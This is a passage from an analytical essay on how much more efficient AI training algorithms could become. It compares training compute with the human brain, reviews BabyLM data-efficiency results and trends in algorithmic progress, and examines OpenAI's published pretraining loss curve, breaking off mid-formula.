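The best-known attempt to estimate headroom from this comparison is *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025). They concluded that better software could raise effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude. They call the essay a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods.

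The calculation starts from 10^24 FLOP for a human lifetime. Davidson and colleagues then assumed that GPT-6 would exceed GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2, which gave a training run of 10^29 FLOP. If the resulting model were as useful per computation as a brain, its training would have taken 100,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime, a gap of 5 orders of magnitude. They added 4 to 12 more for improving on the brain, for a total of 9 to 17, and took the midpoint of 13.

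The projected 10^29 run hasn't happened, as far as anyone outside the companies knows. OpenAI has since released models named GPT-6, but the largest known run, Grok 4's, is still 200 times smaller. The pattern behind the projection had already broken by GPT-5, which used less training compute than GPT-4.5. If the largest runs keep growing about fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates they have since 2020, a 10^29 run will come a little over three years after Grok 4's. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum essay, forecasts slower growth later on, with a 2031 model using only 11 times as much pretraining compute as a 2028 model.

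If we use Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 10^29, the first part shrinks from 5 orders of magnitude to 2.7, and the midpoint of the total falls from 13 to just under 11. Most of the 2026 Claude models used at most 10^26 FLOP, so for them the first part is at most 2 and the midpoint at most 10.

However, it isn't clear that this swap is right. The calculation depends on how much compute the current recipe would take to produce a model as capable as an adult, and nobody knows which model that would be. Current systems prove theorems that defeated generations of mathematicians. It is much less clear whether they could also learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within a few hours of practice, as an ordinary person can. If the recipe would need 10^29 FLOP to match people across the full range of abilities, then Davidson and colleagues had the right number for this step, whether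 or not anyone ever does a training run that large.

The brain figure makes an even larger difference:

| Speed assumed to match the brain (FLOP per second) | FLOP in 10^9 seconds | Grok 4's run (5 × 10^26) is | A 10^29 run would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 50,000 times as large | 10 million times as large |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 500 times as large | 100,000 times as large |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 5 times as large | 1,000 times as large |
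| 10^21 | 10^30 | 2,000 times smaller | 10 times smaller |

Carlsmith puts the probability of the last row below 10%. Even within the range he finds plausible, the compute gap between a frontier run and a childhood ranges from a factor of 5 to 50,000.

Most of the thirteen orders of magnitude come from the other part of the sum, the 4 to 12 for improving on the brain. The essay takes that range from a separate piece that Davidson had not yet published, but it does list the reasons for it. People spend only a small fraction of their time in focused study, and the material they study could be much better. Evolution searches blindly and had to work within the limits of living tissue. People differ a lot in ability, although their brains are built to nearly the same plan. Davidson and colleagues also call the brain severely undertrained. A brain with 10^14 synapses that hears 10^8 words by age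 13 has a million synapses for every word, while a language model with 12 billion parameters might read 300 billion tokens, or 25 for every parameter.

These are good reasons to think something could beat the brain, but none of them lets us calculate by how much, and the range has odd implications if taken at face value. If a 10^29 FLOP run matches an adult and the best learner needs 13 orders of magnitude less compute, it needs 10^16 FLOP, which one H100 can do in ten seconds. At the upper end of the range, 17 orders, it needs 10^12 FLOP, which takes a millisecond. A learner that read 100 million words with that much compute could use only 10,000 FLOP on each. Even at the lower end, 9 orders, it needs 10^20 FLOP, which takes a little over a day on one chip.

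The estimate is easier to defend if the gain depends on scale. With 10^29 FLOP, the best learner would then match what the current recipe could do with 10^42. That may well be true if the recipe's scaling curve is nearly flat at that scale. But nobody will ever do a 10^42 FLOP run to check, and on a flat curve, thirteen orders of magnitude of compute could correspond to a modest difference in loss.

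### One gaming card

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, makes the bolder guess that AI with human-level ability and speed will need about as much hardware as one consumer gaming graphics card, both to train from scratch and to run. He puts the training compute at a thousandth of what developers were using for language models in 2022. GPT-4's training run took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a thousandth is about 2 × 10^22. A good gaming card does roughly 10^14 FLOP per second and would take a little over six years to do that much.

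The figure of 2 × 10^22 FLOP is near the bottom of the range that follows from Carlsmith's estimates, though it sounds outlandishly low next to a data centre. Byrnes's argument doesn't require a learner that beats the brain, but it does depend on the brain using little compute and on someone working out its algorithm.

Byrnes's reasons concern the second condition. The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, consists of about 100 million similar units, and he considers it a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings. The algorithm's description has to fit in the genome, which is small. It also can't owe much to the short period of evolution since our split from chimpanzees. With the same design, unmodified, people went on to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which resembles a task on the African savannah. So a compact, general learning method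 exists, and nobody knows how it works. Byrnes regards today's scaling laws as irrelevant to a different method. LSTMs, for example, already follow a different curve from transformers.

*Foom & Doom 1* says only that its hardware figure rests on Byrnes's opinions about which computations the brain performs, and refers readers elsewhere for some of the reasoning. Memory looks like the weak point. If a synapse stores about 5 bits, as Cannell estimates, then 10^14 synapses hold about 60 terabytes, while a gaming card has a few dozen gigabytes. An efficient program on that card would have to do the brain's job with less than a thousandth of the brain's storage. Most of what synapses store may be redundant, but that further assumption is as uncertain as anything in Carlsmith's estimate.

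The obvious reply is that someone would have found such an algorithm by now. Byrnes answers that there was a million-dollar prize for proving the Riemann hypothesis and nobody had managed that either, even though the proof might turn out to be elegant. The example has aged in an interesting way, because people working with AI proved the hypothesis in November 2026. Byrnes doubts that language models will be more than a helpful tool in finding the brain's algorithm. (He also thinks its discovery would bring a very sudden jump in capability, which is a separate argument.)

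### Did evolution do the training?

Evolution has already shaped a newborn's brain, so a childhood may be the wrong thing to compare with a training run. In a 2020 forecast of when AI might transform the economy, Ajeya Cotra, then Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, listed several biological "anchors" for the compute that training such an AI might take. The lifetime anchor was the 10^24 FLOP of a growing brain. The evolution anchor was the computation done by the nervous systems of all our animal ancestors over about a billion years, roughly 10^41 FLOP, or two hundred trillion times Grok 4's training run. If childhood is only the final fine-tuning after a pretraining run of that size, the brain took far more compute to train than Grok 4 did.

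The genome is too small for evolution to have passed on anything like a set of trained parameters. It has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, or 750 megabytes, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain. The brain's synapses hold something like 80,000 times as many bits. Evolution must have passed on something closer to a learning algorithm, a wiring plan and a set of drives that make a baby look at faces and babble.

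This reply has limits, because a small amount of information can save a vast amount of search. The work on universal search shows that 30 well-chosen bits can speed up a search a billionfold, and one percent of the genome is 60 million bits. Evolution may have done an enormous search and left a very compact result. That hardly affects the size of the gap, since a learner that starts from a compact program is still a legitimate learner and a developer has to find the program only once. But it does affect how hard the gap is to close, because the brain may owe its efficient learning to that search. Human researchers don't have to search as blindly as evolution did, but nobody knows how much that helps.

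In a 2021 essay, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against this whole method because different designs use resources so differently that one design's consumption is almost no guide to another's. The brain runs on about 20 watts, for example, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI arrives when computers can draw 20 watts. His objection is strong against forecasts, which were his target, because 10^24 FLOP is not the point at which a transformer reaches human ability. It is weaker against the claim that some method reaches human ability with about 10^24 FLOP, provided Carlsmith's number is a fair estimate of the computation needed to imitate the brain on a chip. Yudkowsky expected that a better algorithm might need far less computation than the brain uses.

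### Is the brain already near the limit?

Cannell disagrees with Davidson and colleagues, arguing that evolution has already brought the brain to within about a factor of ten of the physical limits on energy efficiency for a device of its size.

Brains and chips both consist mostly of wiring, and sending a bit along a wire takes some minimum energy per nanometre, because thermal noise would otherwise corrupt the signal. For the total length of the brain's wiring, carrying an average of 10 bits per second, that minimum comes to about 1 watt. The whole brain runs on roughly 10 watts. Cannell estimates that the synapses need another 0.1 to 1 watt if each has to perform something like an 8-bit multiplication. A 2021 graphics chip drew about 300 watts for a similar number of operations.

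Yudkowsky and others think this is badly wrong. They point out that each signal at a synapse moves thousands of ions, when a minimal switch could use a handful. Cannell replies that a noisy analog device needs about 100,000 charge carriers to multiply with 8-bit accuracy, which is about as many ions as cross the membrane. The dispute therefore depends largely on precision, because the number of carriers needed rises exponentially with the number of bits. The direct measurements that Cannell cites put the average synapse, at least in the hippocampus, closer to 5 bits than 8. Other critics argue that a good electrical wire doesn't have to use the minimum energy again at every nanometre.

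This dispute matters less for algorithmic headroom than it might seem. Energy per operation is a property of the hardware, and Cannell says the essay doesn't directly address how well suited the learned software is to important tasks. A brain could operate at the thermodynamic limit and still waste most of its operations. The dispute does bear indirectly on the 4 to 12 orders of magnitude that Davidson and colleagues add for improving on the brain. If evolution got the brain's energy use nearly right under constant pressure, it seems less likely that it left room for a trillionfold improvement in the learning algorithm. However, some of the limits evolution worked under were specific to tissue. For example, brains can't copy synapses from one another, so every child has to learn to read from the beginning, whereas a developer can copy a trained model in minutes.

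### Words heard and tokens read

Words are easier to count than FLOP. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) says that a 13-year-old may have heard about 100 million words and that Meta's Llama 3 read about 15 trillion tokens. The child's total works out to 21,000 words a day, and since a token is about three quarters of a word, the model read roughly 110,000 words for each one the child heard. The gap was smaller for Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model, which read well over 10,000 words for each one a 13-year-old has heard, according to the organisers of BabyLM, a contest in learning from little text. In 2023 the psychologist Michael Frank put the gap between language models and children at four to five orders of magnitude and suggested possible explanations, including children's innate knowledge, their experience of the physical world, and the fact that people talk back to them.

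The most common objection, based on Frank's second explanation, is that children take in far more than words. The nerve from each eye has about a million fibres. If each carried only one bit per second, a single eye would deliver 10^15 bits, or about 125 terabytes, in a billion seconds. Llama 3's training text comes to around 60 terabytes at four bytes a token, so the child might even take in more raw bytes. But most of what the eye delivers repeats what came a moment earlier, and children who are blind from birth learn to talk and reason perfectly well. Sight therefore probably explains some of the gap in data, though it would be surprising if it explained most of it.

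Another objection is that models' knowledge covers far more than any person's. No teenager can answer exam questions in medicine, contract law and organic chemistry in twenty languages. A large share of those 15 trillion tokens must have gone toward this breadth. Similarly, 500 lifetimes of FLOP doesn't look wasteful if a model contains the knowledge of several hundred specialists. One way around the objection is to train a model on only as many words as a child hears and see whether it learns what a child learns.

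### What models learn from a child's ration of words

BabyLM has run that experiment every year since 2023. Entrants may train on at most 100 million words in its Strict track and 10 million in Strict-Small. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the rules don't cap FLOP. Since 2025, the rules have let entrants show a model each text only about ten times, because no child hears everything said to them dozens of times.

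The models learn grammar surprisingly well. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the 2025 entries matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair. They did worse than both Llama and people on a set of reading-comprehension and inference tasks. Another paper, which won an award at the workshop, reports that models trained on 100 million words are much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation.

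Year-on-year progress is slow. In the 2025 Strict track, the previous year's winning method scored up to 63.0 on the language tasks, compared with 58.4 for the best new entry and 55.4 for a plain GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 design. In Strict-Small, the new winner beat the old method by one point. The compute entrants used was not strongly related to their scores in either track, so small budgets alone don't explain the shortfall, at least within the range of budgets entrants had.

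Some of the language tasks require extra training for each task. Charpentier and colleagues considered putting the questions in a prompt instead, but decided against it because models trained on so little text don't reliably learn from prompts. Earlier research had found that the internal mechanism for learning from examples in a prompt appears only after a model has been trained on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, about twenty to forty times the speech a child hears growing up.

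The 2026 results look much the same. In the Strict track, *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) reports scores for a model that learns for itself how to split words into pieces:

| Test | Guessing | GPT-2 | Best new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the grammatical sentence | 50.0 | 74.7 | 78.2 |
| Elementary world knowledge | 50.0 | 54.4 | 55.4 |
| Tracking where objects are | 20.0 | 16.9 | 22.3 |
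| Everyday physical common sense | 37.5 | 36.6 | 40.0 |

The top Strict-Small entry on the public leaderboard of 8 September averaged 42.25 across nine tests, against 41.80 for the best rival team. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI system did the research for the top entry from start to finish. The competing models barely do better than chance at working out where a key is after someone moves it from a drawer to a box. On physical common sense, the leading entries scored between 36 and 41, and guessing gets 37.5.

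Transformers may still be able to learn from this little text, because the BabyLM entrants are mostly university groups that train small networks for a workshop and try perhaps a few dozen ideas a year. The results are evidence against the objection about breadth, though. A model that reads only as much as a child hears learns decent grammar but has very little grasp of what the sentences are about, so it isn't like a child with narrow knowledge. Most of the gap in data must therefore be a real difference in how much the two learners get out of a word, or in what they bring to it.

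Flapping Airplanes, a laboratory founded to solve the data-efficiency problem, had raised $180 million in seed funding by February 2026, according to Harvard Statistics. Its founders think people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models, and they are willing to replace gradient descent if necessary, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. Jerry Tworek, a former OpenAI researcher, founded Core Automation, a new company with a similar aim. Neither company had a result to compare with a child's when those reports appeared.

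Q Labs runs a contest called Slowrun, which fixes the data at 100 million tokens of web text (less than a child hears by the age of ten) and leaves compute essentially unlimited. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites earlier work in which up to four passes over the same text were nearly as good as fresh text, after which the benefit fell quickly. Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, therefore use the extra passes to train many models instead of one. They train a network of 1.8 billion parameters in short cycles and save a copy at the end of each. Each new copy is trained partly to match the previous one's predictions. At the end they pool the copies' predictions, with weights fitted on text that no copy was trained on. They took the idea of pooling from Solomonoff induction.

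With 256 passes over the text, this gave a data efficiency of about 12, meaning that an ordinary run would need about 12 times as much text to reach the same loss. Using 960 passes, which took almost four times the compute, raised it only to 12.9. On three question-answering tests, data efficiency averaged 16.

A gain of 12.9 closes about one of the five orders of magnitude between a model and a child, but it takes much more compute. An ordinary run that used a network of the same size and read 12.9 times as much text once would process 1.3 billion tokens. The 960 passes process 96 billion, about 75 times as many. The pooled model also takes more compute to use, since every copy in the pool has to process every question, and the best pool for the 256-pass run had 128 copies. Slowrun's entrants deliberately use more compute to save data. If the middle of Carlsmith's range is right, a child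 uses less of both, and no entry in either contest has come close to doing that.

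## Trends in efficiency over time

Comparing a training run with a childhood gives a rough estimate of how far the run is from one better learner, but it doesn't show whether researchers are closing the gap. To measure that, people track how much the compute needed for a fixed result falls each year. Published results covering more than a decade suggest that it falls roughly threefold a year, with wide error bars. The internal numbers OpenAI released in November 2026 follow a much less regular trend and are harder to convert into compute.

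### Image classifiers

In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, measured how much compute it took to match AlexNet, the neural network that was best at labelling photographs in the ImageNet collection in 2012. They re-implemented popular open-source models and trained them until they reached AlexNet's accuracy. The most efficient model of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. They found much faster progress in translating English into French, where a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 system with 61 times less compute, a halving about every six months.

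In 2022, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu fitted a scaling law with a time trend to published results for image classifiers, without rerunning any experiments. They estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months. They also estimated how much algorithms, compute and data each contributed to better classifiers, by averaging what each adds over every possible order of adding the three. Better algorithms accounted for 25 to 70 percent of the improvement, more compute for 30 to 55 percent and more data for 10 to 30 percent.

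### A trend line through 231 language models

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Erdil and Besiroglu then joined Anson Ho and others to apply the method to text. They collected scores for more than 400 models on three old test texts, two from Wikipedia and one from the Penn Treebank collection. For about 231 of these models, they also found the publication date, the number of parameters and the amount of training text. The models date from 2012 to 2023 and span more than eight orders of magnitude of compute.

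The equation they fitted is a scaling law in which every year of progress makes a model behave as if it were larger and had read more:

L = floor + A × (N × e^(g × t))^(−α) + B × (D × e^(h × t))^(−β)

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and t is the number of years since a reference date. The fitting program finds the growth rates g and h that best explain why newer models outperform older ones with the same N and D. Because training compute is about 6 × N × D, the two rates add, and the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every ln(2)/(g + h) years.

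Ho and colleagues tried about 90 variants of this equation, testing each by leaving out one model, fitting the rest, and predicting the missing model's score. Their preferred variant gave a halving time of 8.4 months, or a 2.7-fold saving per year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The abstract of the NeurIPS version instead gives a 90 percent interval of 2 to 22 months. That estimate is much less certain, because its interval is wider even though a 90 percent interval should be narrower than a 95 percent one from the same fit.

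The difference between halving every 22 months and halving every 2 months becomes large over time. The first is a 1.5-fold saving per year, or about 30-fold over nine years. The second is a 64-fold saving per year, or about 18 quadrillion-fold over nine years. Nobody believes in a saving that large, but the statistics alone don't rule it out very firmly.

The interval is so wide because the estimate divides one small number by another. For example, a 5 percent yearly cut in the reducible loss from better methods has the same effect as multiplying compute by 2.8 each year if the scaling exponent in compute is 0.05, but by only 1.7 if the exponent is 0.10. Developers also made their models bigger while improving their methods, so it is hard to tell from the fit which change lowered the loss.

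At face value, the central estimate implies that improvements in pretraining methods between 2014 and 2023 had the same effect as using 22,000 times as much compute. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so effective compute would have grown 22 billion-fold. But no pair of models in the data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. Ho and colleagues warn that many improvements depend on scale. Some tricks that help small models don't help large ones, and older LSTM networks can be more efficient than transformers at small scale. The researchers found no compelling evidence that a developer could combine all the modern methods to train a tiny model that matches a huge old one.

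The scaling law that DeepMind published with its Chinchilla model in 2022 brought an efficiency gain that depends on scale. Developers can use it to decide how to divide compute between a bigger network and more text. Ho and colleagues calculate that this cuts the compute needed for the largest models of their day by a factor of 2 to 4.

The fit also counts better data as a better algorithm. If a 2023 model needs less text than a 2018 model, the newer developer may have chosen cleaner text, or text more like Wikipedia, which reduces the text needed without improving the learning method. This is a significant problem because most of the algorithmic progress that Ho and colleagues estimate is in data efficiency. When they compare a 2018 transformer with GPT-3, for instance, 6.4 percent of the improvement comes from data efficiency, 0.8 percent from parameter efficiency, and the remaining 93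 percent from a bigger model and more text.

They also estimated that the transformer itself produced a 7.2-fold saving, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. That is about a fifth of the nine-year gain, measured in orders of magnitude, though the transformer's share is larger in experiments that rerun old and new methods. To test whether progress had sped up, they split the data at each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after every split, but the difference was pronounced only for the 2017 split, and there are too few models to detect a modest change.

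### The price of running a model

All of these estimates are about training. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) studied the cost of running a finished model that reaches a given score. They took the lowest market price per token for each model between April 2024 and November 2025 and multiplied it by the number of tokens the model used on a test. Their largest sample, with 138 prices for 93 models, was for GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. They also used a mathematics contest and a set of real software bugs.

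The price of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year among the best-value models, those that no earlier model beat on both price and score. Across all models, it fell about half as fast. To isolate the contribution of better methods, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at models whose parameters anyone can download. Many companies compete to run these models, so their prices should stay close to the cost of the chips. After dividing out the fall in chip prices, the researchers found a saving of about threefold a year.

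This agrees with the trend for training, but the agreement may be partly luck. Developers can make a model cheaper to run by distillation, which means training a small model on a large one's outputs, but this doesn't make the large model cheaper to train. Companies can also cut running costs by using less exact arithmetic or keeping their chips busier. Gundlach and colleagues say their result is similar to a separate finding that better models raised energy efficiency 3.1-fold from 2023 to 2025. If that is the total for two years, it is only about 1.8-fold a year.

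The cost of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year because they were larger and wrote longer chains of reasoning. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its reasoning model o3 at a high setting on a set of visual puzzles. When Gundlach and colleagues held the price of running the test constant, scores on the science questions rose about half as fast as they did without that limit. The slowdown was much smaller for mathematics and software. They suggest that reinforcement learning helped more there, since it can improve a model without directly making it more expensive to run.

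### OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki published the pretraining losses of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured every loss on one fixed set of code from its own codebase, which it kept out of training. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, adds more exact values for several models from 2024 and 2025. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft ran its MAI-2 base model on the same test.

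| Model | Year | Loss | Typical probability of the true next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 2024 | about 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| o3 | 2025 | 0.902 | 41% |
| MAI-2 (Microsoft) | 2026 | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems | 2026 | about 0.76 | 47% |

The differences in loss look tiny, but Pachocki associates them with new abilities. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could use step-by-step reasoning well. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year, and the groundbreaking solutions started when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki emphasises that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Zvi Mowshowitz questions whether the lower loss caused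 the mathematical ability, since nearly everything about the models was improving at once.

The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models barely changed for almost three years. Mowshowitz points out that the loss of GPT-5.2, from late 2025, was close to GPT-4's, and concludes that OpenAI's progress between the two came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after pretraining. The one clear exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. According to the publication Transformer, its disappointing reception seemed to confirm reports that bigger pretraining runs no longer brought worthwhile gains. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

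Pretraining methods could have improved during the flat period, because loss depends on effective compute. A model with methods three times as efficient and a third of the physical compute will have the same loss as before. OpenAI seems to have used at least some of its gains to reduce compute. It launched GPT-4 at $30 per million input tokens in March 2023 and GPT-4o, which had nearly the same loss, at $5 fourteen months later. This isn't proof, since chips and profit margins also affect prices, but a sixfold price cut is hard to explain without a much cheaper model.

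METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, fitted two straight lines to the curve. Cotra and Denain report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit. The ratio depends on how one draws the lines, and METR now gives a range of about 4 to 10, according to a Swedish news report by Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

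The ratio is so large partly because the loss fell so little before 2026. Over the roughly three and a half years from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by an average of 0.04 to 0.05 a year, about twice the slow rate. The curve would look like this if OpenAI had neglected pretraining for a while and then caught up. Pachocki attributes the 2026 drop mostly to long-term research and investment in compute and less to automation, though he thinks AI could speed up such research sharply as soon as 2027.

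Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss kept falling through the years when OpenAI's was flat, so Anthropic's speed-up in 2026 is less clear. Anthropic's curve also includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and the November model has a much lower loss, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The two companies used different test data, so the curves don't show which one is ahead.

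Capability gains and reductions in loss sped up at different times. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their capability index scores were 130, 133 and 140, according to IT之家. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares four measures of capability, three of which sped up around the time reasoning models appeared, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. The exception was an unusual coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. In 2026 OpenAI's loss fell much faster, but neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's shows a break in its trend.

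One tentative explanation, from Megan Kinniment and two colleagues at METR, is that models also differ in how well they use a long answer, which the loss doesn't measure. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly at this until 2025 and mainly at prediction afterwards. If so, the overall rate of progress could have stayed fairly steady while each half of the recipe advanced in bursts.

### What a drop from 0.91 to 0.76 is worth

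The scaling law converts OpenAI's curve into compute, but the result depends heavily on the loss floor, which Pachocki acknowledges OpenAI doesn't know.

If the floor is 0, reducible loss fell from 0.91 to 0.76, a ratio of 1.20. If the floor is 0.5, it fell from 0.41 to 0.26, a ratio of 1.58. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, the gain in effective compute is the 20th power of the ratio. The figures below are illustrative, and the last column also assumes that OpenAI's physical compute rose 25-fold over the same three and a half years, the ratio of Grok 4's training compute to GPT-4's.

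| Assumed floor | Reducible loss | Gain in effective compute | Gain from methods alone, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 to 0.76 | 37 times | 1.1 times |
| 0.3 | 0.61 to 0.46 | 280 times | 2.0 times |
| 0.5 | 0.41 to 0.26 | 9,000 times | 5.4 times |

So the same two points on the graph could come from methods that hardly improved or from methods that improved faster than Ho and colleagues' trend. The exponent matters just as much. With an exponent of 0.10 instead of 0.05, the gains in effective compute would be about 6, 17 and 95 times.

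The 2026 slope makes some combinations of floor and exponent look unlikely. With an exponent of 0.05, a full year at that slope, starting from a loss of 0.90, would correspond to about a 45-fold increase in effective compute if the floor is 0, and about a 20,000-fold increase if it is 0.5. The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, so with a floor of 0.5, better methods would have to supply the remaining factor of 4,000 in a single year. That is hard to believe, so either the floor for this code is well below 0.5 or the exponent is larger than 0.05.

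Estimates of the lowest possible loss on other text don't help much with code, which is more predictable than most of what people write on the web. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues put the floor for web text at about 0.32 per byte. OpenAI reports a loss of 0.76 per token on code, which is only 0.19 per byte if a token of code covers about four bytes, already below the floor for web text.

With a floor above zero, a straight line on OpenAI's graph would also mean that effective compute was growing faster every year. If the floor is 0.5, for example, going from 0.91 to 0.90 is equivalent to using 1.6 times the compute, and going from 0.76 to 0.75 is equivalent to using 2.2 times. Ho and colleagues could set the floor to zero in their fit without changing the halving time much, probably because most of their models were small and far from any floor.

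### Doubts about the curve

Mowshowitz raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it splits text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and GPT-4o switched to one of about 200,000. A larger vocabulary contains longer tokens, so the same file has fewer of them and each is harder to predict. If the new vocabulary needed 3 percent fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would correspond to about 0.877 per old token, and the nearly flat line from GPT-4 to GPT-4o would hide a real improvement.

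An error like this would make the early part of the curve look too flat and the later acceleration too large. In the example, METR's ratio would fall from 7 to about 5. But the switch happened in 2024, so it can't have produced the drop in 2026. Microsoft's model uses the same tokens as OpenAI's current models, so the problem doesn't affect that comparison either.

The test set is also small, as OpenAI admits, which makes each model's average noisy. But all the models are tested on the same code, and a passage that is hard for one is usually hard for the others, so much of the noise cancels when we compare them. The difference of 0.002 between GPT-4o and o3 could easily be noise, but a drop of 0.15 almost certainly isn't. A more serious worry is that one company's code may not be typical. If newer models were trained on more code written in the same style and with the same tools, they will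 do better on this test without being better learners in general.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the whole shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but concedes it is possible, given how little test data there is. Results from two other companies don't confirm the sevenfold ratio, but together they make it unlikely that the recent improvement is an artefact. Microsoft got 0.819, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with a model that presumably never trained on OpenAI's private code. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, on different test data.

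### Why the rate doesn't show the distance left

If the central estimate is right, researchers cut the compute needed for pretraining by a factor of 22,000 between 2014 and 2023. If the best possible method needs a million times less compute than the methods of 2014, further gains of threefold a year would reach that limit about three and a half years after 2023, which is roughly now. If it needs a trillion times less, gains could continue at the same rate until about 2039. The results up to 2023 could be identical in both cases, and Ho and colleagues' equation would fit them equally well because it has no term for a limit.

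Progress might slow as algorithms approach the limit, since researchers tend to find the easy improvements early. But the rate also depends on effort. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that compute budgets doubled about every six months, and the number of people working on language models also grew enormously. Steady progress under rapidly growing effort would suggest that improvements are getting harder to find, and the extra effort could hide this for years.

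Progress can also slow while there is still a lot of room for improvement. By late 2025, almost three years of work had barely reduced OpenAI's loss, as if the method were near its limit, but within months the loss was falling faster than at any time since GPT-4.

The trend also covers only methods that people have already built. The models Ho and colleagues studied are nearly all neural networks that learn by gradient descent, and a learner as data-efficient as a child would lie far off the trend line. Extending the line can't show whether a chip could run such a learner or how long it would take to find one.

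The price data come closer to measuring how much efficiency is left to gain, at least for particular tasks. Among models with the highest scores on the science questions, prices fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold among those with the lowest. Perhaps developers first reach a new level of skill inefficiently and then remove the waste, leaving less to save at older levels. But Gundlach and colleagues suggest that other economic or technical differences may explain the gap, such as more use of distillation in the stronger models. Companies also have little reason to make a model cheaper at a level of skill that customers no longer want.

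## Experiments that rerun old and new methods

An experiment can cleanly separate the effect of a better method from the effect of more compute, which a trend line through published results can't do. Researchers train an abandoned design on the same text as a current one and measure how much more compute the old design needs to reach the same loss. Few people have done this because it takes chip time to train networks that nobody wants to use.

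### Bringing back the LSTM

Before 2017 the best language models were mostly LSTMs. An LSTM reads one token at a time and keeps a fixed-size list of numbers to remember everything so far, whereas a transformer can look back at every earlier token. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al.) compares the two after training both on the same collection of web text. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million, thousands of times fewer than a commercial model has.

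The researchers tried to make the comparison fair to the LSTM. They tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction to the parameters, for every design. They used a single layer because two layers did worse. They removed dropout, an old method for limiting memorisation that switches off random parts of the network during training. Removing it alone cut the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9.

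The researchers then removed a modern transformer's improvements one at a time. Most were worth less than a factor of two. Moving normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network, to an earlier point in each layer saved a factor of 1.87. Replacing plain gradient descent with Adam, which adapts the size of each parameter's correction, saved a factor of 1.67. The choice among common schedules for lowering the learning rate made less than 5 percent difference.

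When the researchers compared the complete modern transformer with the LSTM, the gain was a factor of 7.9, well below the 21.7 that comes from multiplying all the separate gains, including the switch from LSTMs. Several of the improvements presumably fix the same problems, so each helps less when another is already in place.

The researchers took estimates from earlier work for other advances they couldn't easily test. These were gains of about 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the network works on each token, up to 1.68 for better ways of cutting text into tokens, and at most 3 for better data. Even with these included, the total gain at small scale stays under 100, while the statistical trend of a halving every eight months implies 22,000 over roughly the same period.

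### Why the gain depends on the size of the run

Most of that discrepancy could come from the scale of the experiments. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5, which takes a larger run. The transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows, with a fitted exponent of 0.093 against the LSTM's 0.067. Neither undoing four of the later refinements at once nor replacing Adam changed the transformer's exponent much.

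The formula for a scale-dependent gain follows from the scaling law. Suppose an old method has a reducible loss of B × C^(−a) and a new one has B × C^(−a′), with the same constant B and a larger exponent a′. The two losses are equal when the old method's compute is the new method's compute raised to the power a′/a. The compute-equivalent gain is therefore

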